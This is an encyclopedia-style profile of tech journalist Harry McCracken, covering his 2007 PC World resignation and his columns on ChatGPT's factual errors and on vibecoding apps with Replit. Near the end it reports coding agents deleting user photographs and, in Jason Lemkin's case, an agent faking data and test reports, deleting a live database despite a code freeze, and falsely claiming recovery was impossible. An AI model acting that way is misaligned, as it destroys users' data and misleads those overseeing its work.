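# Harry McCracken's Plugged In newsletter and its commentary on generative AI

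## Harry McCracken and the Plugged In newsletter

Harry McCracken is an American technology journalist. He is global technology editor of Fast Company, a US business magazine, and writes its technology newsletter, Plugged In. Since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he has written repeatedly about generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Like a product reviewer, he tries the software on his own tasks and tells readers how it went.

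### Career

McCracken joined PC World, a monthly computer magazine with a companion website, as an associate editor in October 1994, according to his farewell note, which Silicon Valley Watcher reproduced in its 2008 article *PC World Chief Editor Leaving To Launch New Tech Site*. By 2008 he was editor in chief of both the magazine and the site, a post he had held since 2003, according to HuffPost's contributor biography, *Harry McCracken*. A speaker biography from SFELC, a group for engineering managers, describes the magazine as the highest-circulation technology publication in the world.

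McCracken left PC World in 2008 and founded Technologizer, a website about personal technology. From February 2012 to May 2014, he was an editor at large for Time, and Technologizer was part of Time's website. Later in 2014 he joined Fast Company, where he runs the technology coverage in print, online, on social media and at events, and also writes a column.

Some of McCracken's best-received work is about history. On his Technologizer biography page, he lists a 2011 prize for an article on Polaroid's SX-70 instant camera and another for a piece on the origin of the insult "fanboy". He also mentions working with the television programme Dateline NBC on an investigation of the PC repair trade and, many years ago, editing a magazine about cartoons called Animato. He knows animation history well enough to recognise a wrong answer without looking it up, and he later used that knowledge to check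 ChatGPT.

McCracken says on Big Think's *Harry McCracken* page that he has never thought of himself as an early adopter, although people who know his work sometimes call him one.

### The resignation from PC World

Readers may reasonably ask how freely a reviewer at an advertising-funded magazine can criticise its advertisers. An episode in McCracken's career bears on this question.

On 2 May 2007, McCracken told the PC World staff that he was resigning. The technology news site CNET reported in *PC World editor resigns over apparent ad pressure* that, according to three anonymous sources, he told the meeting that Colin Crawford had been pressing him to avoid stories that criticised major advertisers. Crawford was an executive at the magazine's publisher, International Data Group (IDG). Wired News reported the same evening that Crawford had killed a draft called "Ten Things We Hate About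 Apple". Crawford denied that advertiser pressure was involved. McCracken would say only that he had disagreed with management.

Crawford had been chief executive of PC World for two months, after ten years as chief executive of Macworld, IDG's magazine about Apple's computers. IDG also ran the Macworld convention, where Steve Jobs had introduced the iPhone that January. Sam Whitmore, an analyst of technology publishing, said in The New York Times' *A Nod to Journalistic Integrity Is Seen in an Editor's Return* (2007) that Apple was "not just any advertiser", because Jobs had a reputation for trying to influence what journalists wrote about the company. This is not evidence that Apple asked for anything. Apple did not return the newspaper's calls, and no report of the affair describes a complaint from the company.

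The dispute lasted a week. On 9 May Robert Carrigan, president of IDG Communications, told the staff that McCracken would stay on as vice-president and editor in chief and that Crawford would go back to IDG to run its online strategy. Churbuck (2007), in *Editor in Chief Harry McCracken Returns to PC World*, quoted the announcement and gave a commercial reason for the reversal, arguing that no large technology publisher could risk losing readers at the time, let alone having its ethics doubted. Churbuck had worked at the rival PC Week in the 1980s, when the trade press had a terrible reputation, and recalled a Wall Street Journal reporter grilling him about rumours of graft and advertiser pressure. He added that in 13 years he had never seen evidence that a publisher had stifled a story.

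Crawford apologised to the editorial staff, and PC World published the Apple article. McCracken told Krazit (2007), in a short interview for *PC World editor returns as IDG exec reassigned*, that the resignation had become "a far larger statement about editorial independence than I thought". The following year American Business Media, a trade association, gave him its Timothy White award for editorial integrity.

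Accounts differed on how much was in dispute. An IDG representative had suggested that the quarrel concerned only the Apple story, but Wired News reported that after McCracken left, Crawford told the staff that several stories lay behind it and that the marketing department would have a larger say in editorial work. If that report was right, the Apple list set off the dispute, but McCracken was resisting a change in how the magazine would run.

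It is also unclear whether McCracken won the dispute outright. PC World ran the article beside a companion piece, "Ten Things We Love About Apple", which some observers suspected was a compromise to placate the company. McCracken told The New York Times that the companion piece had always been planned. He agreed that editors had worked on the critical article after the dispute, because it was still a draft, but said they hadn't considered how Apple might react. Nobody published the draft, so his account can't be checked against it.

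McCracken called the article "a fun little story that would get people talking" and admitted that it contained no news, and Engadget's *McCracken returns as PC World editor in chief* (2007) found little substance in it. That arguably makes his resignation more telling, because he gave up one of the best jobs in his trade over who decides what gets published, even though no scoop was at stake.

The magazine's usual conduct is probably better evidence than one dramatic week. Under McCracken, PC World surveyed the reliability of computer manufacturers and gave poor ratings to several that advertised in it. It accused advertisers of bait-and-switch tactics and price gouging, and it ran a regular column on defects in Microsoft's software. McCracken said several advertisers had pulled their ads over the years after bad reviews, most recently a month before he resigned.

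McCracken has more than once printed criticism that cost his employer money, but that independence doesn't establish whether he judges new technology correctly. A writer whom advertisers can't pressure may still take a company's announcement at face value, so McCracken's record on AI has to be checked column by column.

### Plugged In and his other Fast Company writing

Plugged In is a weekly email newsletter. An issue usually consists of a first-person essay by McCracken on one subject, followed by links to other technology stories from Fast Company. The magazine also posts the essays on its website alongside its other articles, so a reader who arrives from a search engine can easily mistake a newsletter issue for an ordinary article, or vice versa.

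Plugged In covers technology in general, including AI. Fast Company has a separate newsletter only for AI, AI Decoded, written by senior reporter Mark Sullivan. LeadingAge Ohio's *Five AI Newsletters to Make You Sound Smart Quickly* (2025) mentioned AI Decoded in passing in a list of recommendations. Because Fast Company covers AI separately, McCracken can write about it when it relates to something he was already doing and ignore most of the industry's weekly news.

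Two of his Fast Company articles mark the start and end of this account. *If ChatGPT doesn't get a better grasp of facts, nothing else matters*, from January 2023, states its conclusion in its title. The later article, *Why vibecoding your own apps is so amazing—and exasperating*, is about making software by describing it in ordinary language while an AI writes the code. Neither is confirmed as an issue of Plugged In, and although the ChatGPT column has the same first-person manner, its text never mentions the newsletter.

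### Judging a technology by using it

On the Technologizer page, McCracken describes his life's work as helping people "get more out of the technology" they own. This is a service journalist's aim, and PC World, known for its product reviews and how-to articles, was a natural place to develop it. It also determines what he treats as evidence, since the way to help readers decide whether a product is worth the trouble is to use it for something that matters and see what happens.

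The usual evidence in McCracken's columns is his account of what he asked an AI system for, what he got and whether he could use it. He doesn't offer scores or projections. Researchers, by contrast, run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or an agreed method of grading, and report the share that a system gets right. Other researchers can repeat the test on the next system and compare the results. Forecasters take a series of such results, or figures for spending or computing power, and project them forward.

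This approach catches problems that a benchmark made of separate questions can miss, such as a program being tiresome to work with for a week, or doing nine steps well and then ruining the result at the tenth. Someone who wants a finished product finds these problems quickly. The reviewer also picks the task, so a company cannot prepare for it the way it can for a well-known test whose questions have circulated for years.

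Relying on one person's experience also has weaknesses. It is a small sample, and it reveals even less about generative AI because the same request can bring a different answer each time. A camera that takes a blurred picture in the shop will probably do so at home, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong on Tuesday may get it right on Wednesday. A columnist who tries it a few times can show that an error happens, but not how often. PC World's reliability surveys dealt with this problem by gathering reports on many machines, which a column doesn't have.

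Hands-on reviews of AI products also go out of date quickly, because AI companies replace their models several times a year. When McCracken reports that a chatbot failed at something in January 2023, a single test can't show whether the failure was specific to that version or common to the technology. He also can't test products that companies have only promised. In judging those, his only advantage over other readers of the announcement is his long memory of earlier ones.

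### Generative AI, language models and ChatGPT

Most of the generative AI that McCracken has written about runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by calculating which continuations of the text so far are likely, adding one of them, and repeating the process.

An article in The Conversation illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical training text of seven short sentences about bears. Four are true, for instance that bears have claws and that they sometimes eat fish. The other three all read "Bears are secretly robots." A model trained on this text would be more likely to produce the claim about robots than anything else, because that sequence of words is the most frequent and nothing in the procedure checks whether it is true.

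A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a language model. The user types a question or an instruction, and the model replies by predicting a continuation of the conversation so far. The distinction between chatbot and model matters when reading reviews because a company can replace the model without renaming the chatbot.

A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Falsehoods in the training text can cause one, as with the robot bears. Hallucinations also happen when the training text contained little or nothing on the subject. The model still produces a plausible continuation, which for a question about a book or a film is a title, a name and a year, whether or not such a work exists. The false sentence is as fluent as a true one, so readers can't tell from the style that it is false.

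The term was in use by the time ChatGPT came out. In December, Fortune (2022) cited a blog post by Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and AI researcher, who considered such systems fun to play with but inherently unreliable. In his example, a chatbot asked to explain why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk might reply that porcelain helps to balance the milk's nutritional content. The user introduces the falsehood, and the model supplies reasons for it. Meta had already withdrawn its chatbot Galactica because of unreliability in mid-November, three days after releasing it.

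The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a language model from its GPT-3 family, on 30 November 2022. The chatbot answered typed requests on almost any subject in clear, well-organised prose, without looking anything up.

Observers immediately disagreed about how much ChatGPT's errors mattered. In an analysis that PBS published, one writer argued that colleagues who dismissed ChatGPT for its many untrue statements were missing the point, since people already had Google for finding facts. McCracken took nearly the opposite view in his first column on the subject.

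## ChatGPT's errors and its first practical uses, 2022 to 2023

In a Fast Company column published about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, McCracken wrote that no other piece of new computer science had seemed so impossible to him at first sight, not even the 2007 iPhone. But whenever he asked ChatGPT about a subject he knew well, he found it "deeply untrustworthy".

### The first TV cartoon

Since he knew a lot about animation, McCracken asked ChatGPT several times to name the first TV cartoon. It gave a different answer each time. He listed five of the answers, all wrong.

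| ChatGPT's answer | ChatGPT's description | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| The Flintstones | ABC series from 1960 | A real TV cartoon, but not the first |
| The New Adventures of Pinocchio | NBC series from 1949 by Guido Martina and Angelo Bioletto | Nonexistent, or very different from the description |
| The Adventures of Peg o' the Ring | Max Fleischer cartoon that aired on 30 April 1933 | A live-action cinema serial from 1916, with no connection to Fleischer |
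| The Creation | Experimental Bray Studios cartoon from 1930 | Nonexistent, or very different from the description |
| The Funk Popilin Show | Show from 1929 | Imaginary |

Some of these answers contain real names. Max Fleischer was a famous animator and Peg o' the Ring was a real title, but ChatGPT combined them and added a false date. Anyone who looked up either name would find that it was real, which makes the answer seem more accurate than it is.

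Crusader Rabbit is usually considered the first cartoon made for television. McCracken dates it to 1950, when it began to air in syndication, meaning that individual stations bought it instead of a network. *The Hare Raising Tales of Crusader Rabbit* (Collier, 2018) also calls it the first. NBC agreed to carry the show in autumn 1948 but changed its mind a few months later, so the distributor Jerry Fairbanks sold it to stations himself. McCracken added that a couple of earlier programmes have some claim to the title. However, none of ChatGPT's five answers was a serious candidate. It had mentioned Crusader Rabbit in passing a couple of times, so the name was evidently in its training data, but it still produced The Funk Popilin Show when he asked.

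McCracken also noticed that ChatGPT got events in the wrong order and merged people with similar backgrounds. Sometimes it offered vague remarks that required no knowledge of the subject. Even its mostly accurate answers often contained a basic mistake. One credited John Sculley, a former chief executive of Apple, with the iPod, which came out eight years after he left the company. This error is arguably worse than an imaginary cartoon because Sculley did run Apple and Apple did make the iPod, so only someone who remembers the dates will notice anything wrong.

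Many commentators worried that students would have ChatGPT do their homework. McCracken was more concerned about honest people who would use it for research, believe its mistakes and pass them on, because such errors are very hard to remove once they have spread. He thought this explained why Google, whose researchers had invented the type of model behind ChatGPT, was nervous about putting anything similar into its search engine.

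McCracken gave OpenAI some credit for candour. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ChatGPT "a preview of progress" and admitted that much work remained on truthfulness. OpenAI also warned in its FAQ that the chatbot could "occasionally" be wrong, though in McCracken's experience it was wrong far more often. He also expected the experimental phase to end soon. Microsoft was reportedly considering investing another $10 billion in OpenAI and planning to build the technology into Bing and Word. McCracken hoped that OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, would be a breakthrough in accuracy before that happened.

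McCracken did approve of two uses. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had asked ChatGPT which styles of shoe every man should own, and it had suggested oxfords, loafers, sneakers and Chelsea boots. Readers can judge that list for themselves, and bad advice about shoes does society no harm. McCracken's colleague Jared Newman was using ChatGPT to write bedtime stories starring his children, and bedtime stories are meant to be fiction. Both examples seem inconsistent with the headline's claim that nothing else matters until ChatGPT gets better at facts. The column itself supports the narrower claim that ChatGPT was unsafe for questions whose answers the user couldn't judge.

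### Why one question gets several answers

A language model calculates which words are likely to come next instead of storing one answer to each question. The chatbot software then usually picks among those words at random, favoring the likelier ones. Early picks constrain later ones, so once a reply contains "The Adventures of", the model has to complete a title that begins that way and then supply a matching date and maker.

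For example, a hypothetical model might give the answers A, B, C and D to a question with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. If someone asks the question twice, in separate conversations, the chance of getting the same answer both times is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or only 30%.

Five different answers in a row suggest an even wider spread. If ten answers were equally likely, five separate attempts would all give different answers about 30% of the time. With twenty, they would do so about 58% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because McCracken didn't say whether he started a new conversation for each attempt. If he stayed in the same one, the model's input included its earlier answers, and the repeated question may well have prompted it to try something else.

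If D were the correct answer, a user would see it only once in ten attempts. A developer could set the software to always choose the most likely continuation. This would make the replies much more consistent, but if the most likely answer were false, everyone would get the same false answer.

Humphrys Computing's *Generative AI* describes repeatedly asking about the marriage of the 9th Earl of Pembroke and getting a string of false answers. Several of them agreed on the same bride and the same date, 16 June 1791. Asking twice can therefore reveal an error if the replies conflict, since at least one must be wrong, but matching replies are little evidence that the answer is correct.

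The fact-checking site PolitiFact found similar problems in May 2023, when it gave ChatGPT 40 claims that its reporters had already rated for accuracy. ChatGPT matched their ratings half of the time, and its answers were inconsistent. McCracken had tried only one question, on a subject he knew, and PolitiFact's results make it less likely that he had just picked a subject ChatGPT handled unusually badly.

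### Was fact-finding the wrong use?

Jonathan May, whose analysis PBS published in February 2023, agreed with McCracken about how ChatGPT behaves. When ChatGPT gave him titles of books by presidents, he had to check them on Google. He argued that such errors were beside the point because he already had Google, so getting the same facts in conversation would not improve his life much.

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told The Guardian that thinking of chatbots as a new form of search was "just wrong". He also thought that ordinary users, rather than researchers or executives, should decide what the technology was for.

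These two recommendations turned out to conflict. McCracken had predicted that people would sincerely use ChatGPT for research, and no expert could stop them. Google and Microsoft then encouraged it. In the second week of February 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, and a day later Microsoft presented a version of Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. McCracken's colleague Mark Sullivan described the rush in Fast Company's *We need to talk about Microsoft and Google’s underwhelming chatbot debuts*. One of Google's own promotional images showed Bard giving a wrong answer. Sullivan thought that language models were more useful in search for interpreting users' queries than for writing the results. The blogger Dmitri Brereton found that Microsoft's demonstration was also full of errors, which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) recounted in *Bing* a week after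 the event.

It is hard to tell users they have misunderstood a product when the two largest search companies are selling it to them as search. May's argument is still good advice for deciding when to use ChatGPT, but it fails as a defence of the product.

Later evidence also supports McCracken. When ChatGPT turned three in November 2025, OpenAI published data on how people used it, which TechPlugged's *ChatGPT* page summarised as a strong preference for practical help over creative experiments. This suggests that bedtime stories were unlikely to become ChatGPT's main use, but it doesn't measure how many people rely on ChatGPT for facts, because practical help includes drafting emails as well as looking things up.

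The Encyclopedia of Arkansas's *How Much Can You Trust AI?* describes almost exactly the person McCracken was worried about. A reader asked the staff for a newspaper article linking the bank robber Charles "Pretty Boy" Floyd to a 1913 killing in central Arkansas, and insisted that one of the encyclopedia's entries cited it. A staff member searched two large newspaper archives and found nothing. Floyd would have been nine at the time. The reader then explained that her source was ChatGPT. She hadn't tried to deceive anyone, and she had acted responsibly by asking for the original article. The false claim got no further because an expert took the time to check it, which won't happen in most cases.

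### Three uses of the paid version

By May 2023 McCracken was paying $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, which gave him GPT-4, add-on programs and a connection to Bing. He wrote about three jobs it had done well. The New York State Society of CPAs, an accountants' association, summarised his article in *Tech Writer Finds Three Reliable Uses for ChatGPT*.

McCracken had dropped the AAA battery from his electric toothbrush down the bathroom sink. Google led him to plumbing companies' websites. ChatGPT recommended a telescoping tool with a magnet on the end, so he bought one at Home Depot, "and it worked like a charm". In January, he had found ChatGPT bad at questions of fact like this one. This time he could test the answer by lowering a magnet into the drain, and if it had failed he would have lost the price of the tool.

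His second task involved Cascading Style Sheets, or CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks. He found plenty of help online, but it often offered several possible solutions, and he would have had to work out which one applied. ChatGPT wrote code for his exact situation that he could paste in. He could again check the result quickly, this time by looking at the page. That check could miss errors, because code that works on one screen can go wrong on another, but he would probably notice any that mattered to him.

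For the third use, McCracken pasted an article into ChatGPT, asked for headlines, and used an edited version of one of its suggestions. He couldn't have used Google instead, because a search engine can't suggest a headline for an unpublished article. He knew what the article said and had edited magazines for years, so he was about as well placed as anyone to reject a bad suggestion.

In all three cases, McCracken could judge the result more easily than he could have produced it. This fits the January column, where the shoe list had passed for a similar reason and the TV cartoon would have fooled most people because checking it takes knowledge or research.

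McCracken also had ChatGPT write short summaries of his Fast Company articles for search engines, which he could check against the articles. He was excited about using it to summarise transcripts of his interviews too, although it could handle only about ten minutes of transcript at a time. This second use is harder to defend on the same grounds, because he would have to reread the transcript to be sure the summary was right, which is the work he wanted to avoid. Misquoting a source would also be much more serious than writing a weak headline.

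The article could not fully support the word "reliable" in the accountants' title. McCracken recovered only one battery, and he chose these examples because they had worked. He was also using a newer model than in January, one that could search the web. His account does not show how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from picking suitable tasks.

McCracken also asked ChatGPT to write its own version of "this newsletter", which suggests that the article was an issue of Plugged In. He invited readers to compare that version with his. He said he couldn't root for AI to become a better writer than he was, since he writes for a living, but he was "not too panicky" about becoming obsolete yet.

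### The Microsoft cover story

McCracken also profiled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for the September 2023 issue of Fast Company. *The Front-Runner* (McCracken, 2023) opens at a Microsoft conference in Seattle that May, where a quarter of a million people, most of them online, had gathered to hear Nadella talk about AI. In its introduction, the magazine put Microsoft in "pole position" but said its lead was far from certain.

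McCracken interviewed Nadella, other executives and outside observers for the profile. He wrote that Microsoft was "widely regarded as the pacemaker" in the next great wave of technology, for the first time since the 1990s. He credited the OpenAI technology that had begun to appear in Bing, Excel and other products. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told him that two years earlier he might have ranked the company third or fourth in AI.

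This was a fair statement about Microsoft's reputation among analysts, but it didn't mean that the products were good. By then the errors in Microsoft's demonstration were public, and so was a conversation in which the Bing chatbot had declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist.

McCracken had reason to be careful about predicting Microsoft's future. In *How Microsoft lost its swagger*, a Fast Company column that accompanied the profile, he admitted that when he worked at PC World he had believed the company's dominance might last forever. The mistakes he listed were squeezing Windows onto pocket-sized devices, letting its web browser decay after it had beaten Netscape, and chasing Apple's iPod with its Zune player while Apple was secretly working on the iPhone. He praised Nadella for making the company more self-aware, but wrote only that Microsoft had "a shot" at leading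 in AI.

### Factual accuracy since 2023

When Altman visited India in June 2023, a professor named Bagler pointed out that a hallucination becomes a serious problem when it ends up in a recipe. Altman replied that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years (Fortune, 2023), which meant between December 2024 and June 2025.

In that period, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar published a test in the Columbia Journalism Review in which they asked several chatbots to find and cite news articles. FlowingData's *Testing citation skills and overconfidence of AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots together got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity, a chatbot designed for search, got 37% wrong.

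Later in 2025, the BBC and 22 broadcasters studied how AI assistants answered questions about the news. According to the newsletter AI Promptly, they found problems in 45% of the responses, and in 76% of those from Google's Gemini. These problems included wrong sources and missing context as well as false statements, so the share of untrue answers may be lower than 45%.

Neither study can show whether Altman was right, because nobody had asked the chatbots of 2023 the same questions. SCOTUSblog, a site about the US Supreme Court, offers a closer comparison. In 2023 its writers asked ChatGPT 50 questions about the court and got 21 correct answers, along with some invented facts. When the site returned to the questions more than two years later, many of the answers were more nuanced and included important details that had been missing before. This suggests ChatGPT improved on questions like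 these, though finding and citing a particular article was still a weakness of chatbots in 2025. Companies have since replaced the models in all these tests, so the exact percentages are out of date.

The largest change since McCracken's first column is web search. In January 2023, ChatGPT could draw only on what the model had learned in training. A chatbot with search looks for relevant pages and adds text from them to the conversation before the model writes its answer. This should make the TV cartoon question easy, because pages like Collier's state the answer in one sentence. The chatbot can also give links that show where a claim comes from.

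But search can introduce new errors, because the software may find the wrong page. When Sullivan tried the new Bing for Fast Company's *What it’s like using Microsoft’s chatbot-based Bing search*, it gave eight citations for a trip to Barcelona, but when he asked for Apple's latest quarterly report, it pointed him to one that was a year old. A CNN reviewer, whose article KEYT carried, noted that Bing could also answer the same query differently, partly because it fetched fresh results each time.

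ChatGPT's citations can also be false. In *I asked ChatGPT…*, a word historian describes asking it about the word "fireworks" in May 2025. ChatGPT offered a quotation from 1575 as the first example in the Oxford English Dictionary. The dictionary's first example is from 1528, and the historian could not find the 1575 quotation anywhere. ChatGPT's bibliography nevertheless gave that same day as the access date for the dictionary, which an ordinary reader would have taken as a sign of care.

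OpenAI now warns users about invented quotations and sources in its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which goes well beyond the "occasionally" of 2023. The company says search is available by default, but ChatGPT may be unable to read pages that are paywalled or blocked by their owners. It advises people to treat the output as a first draft and to open the links when accuracy matters. Checking an answer about the first TV cartoon takes a few seconds, but the historian couldn't rule out that the fireworks quotation existed somewhere, even with a university library to search.

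## Building apps with AI and judging new products, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 McCracken asked ChatGPT for answers, headlines and bits of code, and decided for himself what to do with them. By 2025 he was building whole apps with AI software that could delete his files as it worked.

McCracken described vibecoding his own apps in the Fast Company column *Why vibecoding your own apps is so amazing—and exasperating*. He explained what he wanted and left the programming to the AI. Professional programmers also use AI to write code, but they can read the result and correct it. Willison (2026) treats vibecoding and AI-assisted programming as different activities that overlap.

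### Replit and the notes app

He used Replit, which Amjad Masad and his wife, the designer Haya Odeh, started in 2016 as a website where beginners could run code without installing anything. Now, according to Platformer, a user types a sentence and an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions itself, designs, writes, tests and hosts the application. The agent's language model produces only text, but some of that text is commands, such as one to create or delete a file. Other software runs each command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command. Several commands may run before the user looks at anything.

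McCracken built himself a note-taking app, Doolee, which Six Colors, a website about Apple products, called "cleverly named". The site was interested in AI tools because they might let people who can't program make themselves much more sophisticated software than older kinds of automation allowed.

Other readers were less impressed, and by April 2025 people on a forum for outlining software were arguing about McCracken's separate article on the app. Brice (2025), in *How I wrote the notes app of my dreams (no coding required)*, a thread named after the article, attributed some of the hostility to programmers who feared for their jobs. Brice found this ironic, since software had already destroyed so many other jobs, but thought the hostility came mainly from weariness with the hype that accompanies every new technology.

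The notes app also gave McCracken a reason to be wary. When he asked Replit for a login system, it set the default password to "password123" and put a reminder of it on the home screen. He had to start over and give painstaking instructions for two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

McCracken caught this mistake because it was on the screen. A subtler security flaw might have been visible only in the code, and the app would have seemed to work. In his ChatGPT experiments of May 2023, he could judge each result more easily than he could have produced it. Using an app still lets him judge whether it does what he wants, but not whether a stranger could read his notes.

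He also complained that Replit did not accumulate knowledge, whereas a human engineer who has been corrected about passwords will probably remember the correction when building the next login screen. McCracken learned to watch the AI closely and not to expect it to behave like a human colleague.

### The deleted photographs

McCracken's second app was meant to work out where his grandmother had taken her old photographs. While he was developing it with Replit, the AI accidentally deleted over a thousand of them. He recovered the pictures from backups, but concluded that AI tools can make stupid decisions about looking after data.

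This failure differs from ChatGPT's wrong answers about the first TV cartoon. A false sentence does harm only if somebody believes it, so a sceptical reader can prevent the harm by checking. But when an agent runs a command to delete a photograph, the photograph is gone before the user has anything to check.

Because there were backups, the deletion was an annoyance instead of a family disaster. Backups work only if the agent can't reach them, since a copy in a folder it controls could disappear along with the original. They also don't include anything added or changed since the last backup.

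If the agent had been given permission to read the original photos but not alter them, a command to delete them would have failed. An app that guesses where someone took a picture only needs to read the picture and record its guess somewhere else. Restricting permissions is probably the best safeguard for a job like McCracken's, though it helps less when the job involves changing or removing files.

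A confirmation prompt would have paused the agent until McCracken approved the deletion. If it had been clear from the prompt that the agent was about to delete a thousand photographs, he would surely have refused. But a prompt that shows a line of code is not much use to someone who chose vibecoding to avoid dealing with code. People who have approved fifty harmless requests also tend to approve the next one without reading it.

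Despite these problems, McCracken loved both apps and found the process magical, though he hoped it would one day be less painful. He was paying $25 a month for his Replit plan and had spent hundreds of dollars on the notes app and about $40 on the photo app. Hundreds of dollars is a lot for a notes app when so many are free, but his was built to his own wishes.

### Jason Lemkin's database

McCracken was not the only Replit customer to have an accident. A more public one happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry. Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it daily, and he called the process "addictive". According to TechTarget, he complained on 17 July, the eighth day, that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test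 (an automatic check on one part of a program).

Then the agent deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. That instruction was part of the language model's text input, so it only made a forbidden command less likely. A permission setting would have blocked the command whatever the model produced.

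When asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked and violated Lemkin's trust. These statements made the story famous, but they are poor evidence of why the deletion happened. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, by the same process that produced The Funk Popilin Show. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the earlier version of the database. If he had believed this, he might have given up on data that still existed.

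The fake data is arguably more worrying for someone like McCracken, who judges apps by using them, because an app filled with invented records can seem to work.

Masad confirmed the incident and said it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". According to CPO Magazine, Replit immediately began to separate development from production automatically, so that agents would no longer work on an app's live data, and Masad indicated that Lemkin would get a refund. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* reported that he also pointed to Replit's backups and one-click restore function.

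Separating development from production was the right fix for Lemkin's problem. It would help someone in McCracken's position only if the development side held copies of the photographs, because the agent can still delete any originals a user uploads there.

Fast Company interviewed Masad and argued, in an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, that the incident was not a catastrophic software failure, since Replit recovered the data. It considered the larger risk to be vibecoders overestimating what agents can do. Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again and warned others not to use it for live products. The recovery counts in Replit's favour, but the agent failed to follow a clear instruction from Lemkin, which is hard to blame on his expectations.

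Lemkin's bill was also much larger than McCracken's. In about a week, he ran up $607 in usage charges on top of his plan, including $200 in one day, and he estimated that the project would cost about $8,000 a month. Even $200 every day would come to about $6,000 a month, so he must have expected his use to grow.

### Coding agents in 2026

Coding agents have since become ordinary tools for professionals. In March 2026, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AI was generating 70% to 90% of the company's code. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic sells, had said that he hadn't written a line of code himself in months. The co-chief executive of Spotify, which doesn't sell the agent, similarly said that the company's best developers hadn't written any code since December.

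Willison gives a more recent example, closer to what McCracken was doing. He had vibecoded 244 small tools and wanted a better way to browse them. Some of his credits would have gone unused when his weekly allowance reset, so he had an agent running Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model analyse the code of every tool. Visitors to the collection's homepage can now browse by the programming libraries and web services that each tool uses.

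These results are mainly relevant to McCracken's complaint about mistakes. An agent that can work through 244 programs is less likely to choose "password123", and it should also delete fewer photographs by mistake. But people give better agents more work and more access. If one task in 100 goes badly wrong, a user who gives the agent ten tasks a month can expect about one accident every ten months. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable but the user gives it 1,000 tasks a month, the user can expect about one accident every month.

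Each accident can also do more damage at a larger company. McCracken had a thousand photographs at stake, and he had copies of all of them. After a series of problems at Amazon, Fortune noted that small teams can absorb mistakes, while one bad deployment at a company of Amazon's size can affect millions of customers.
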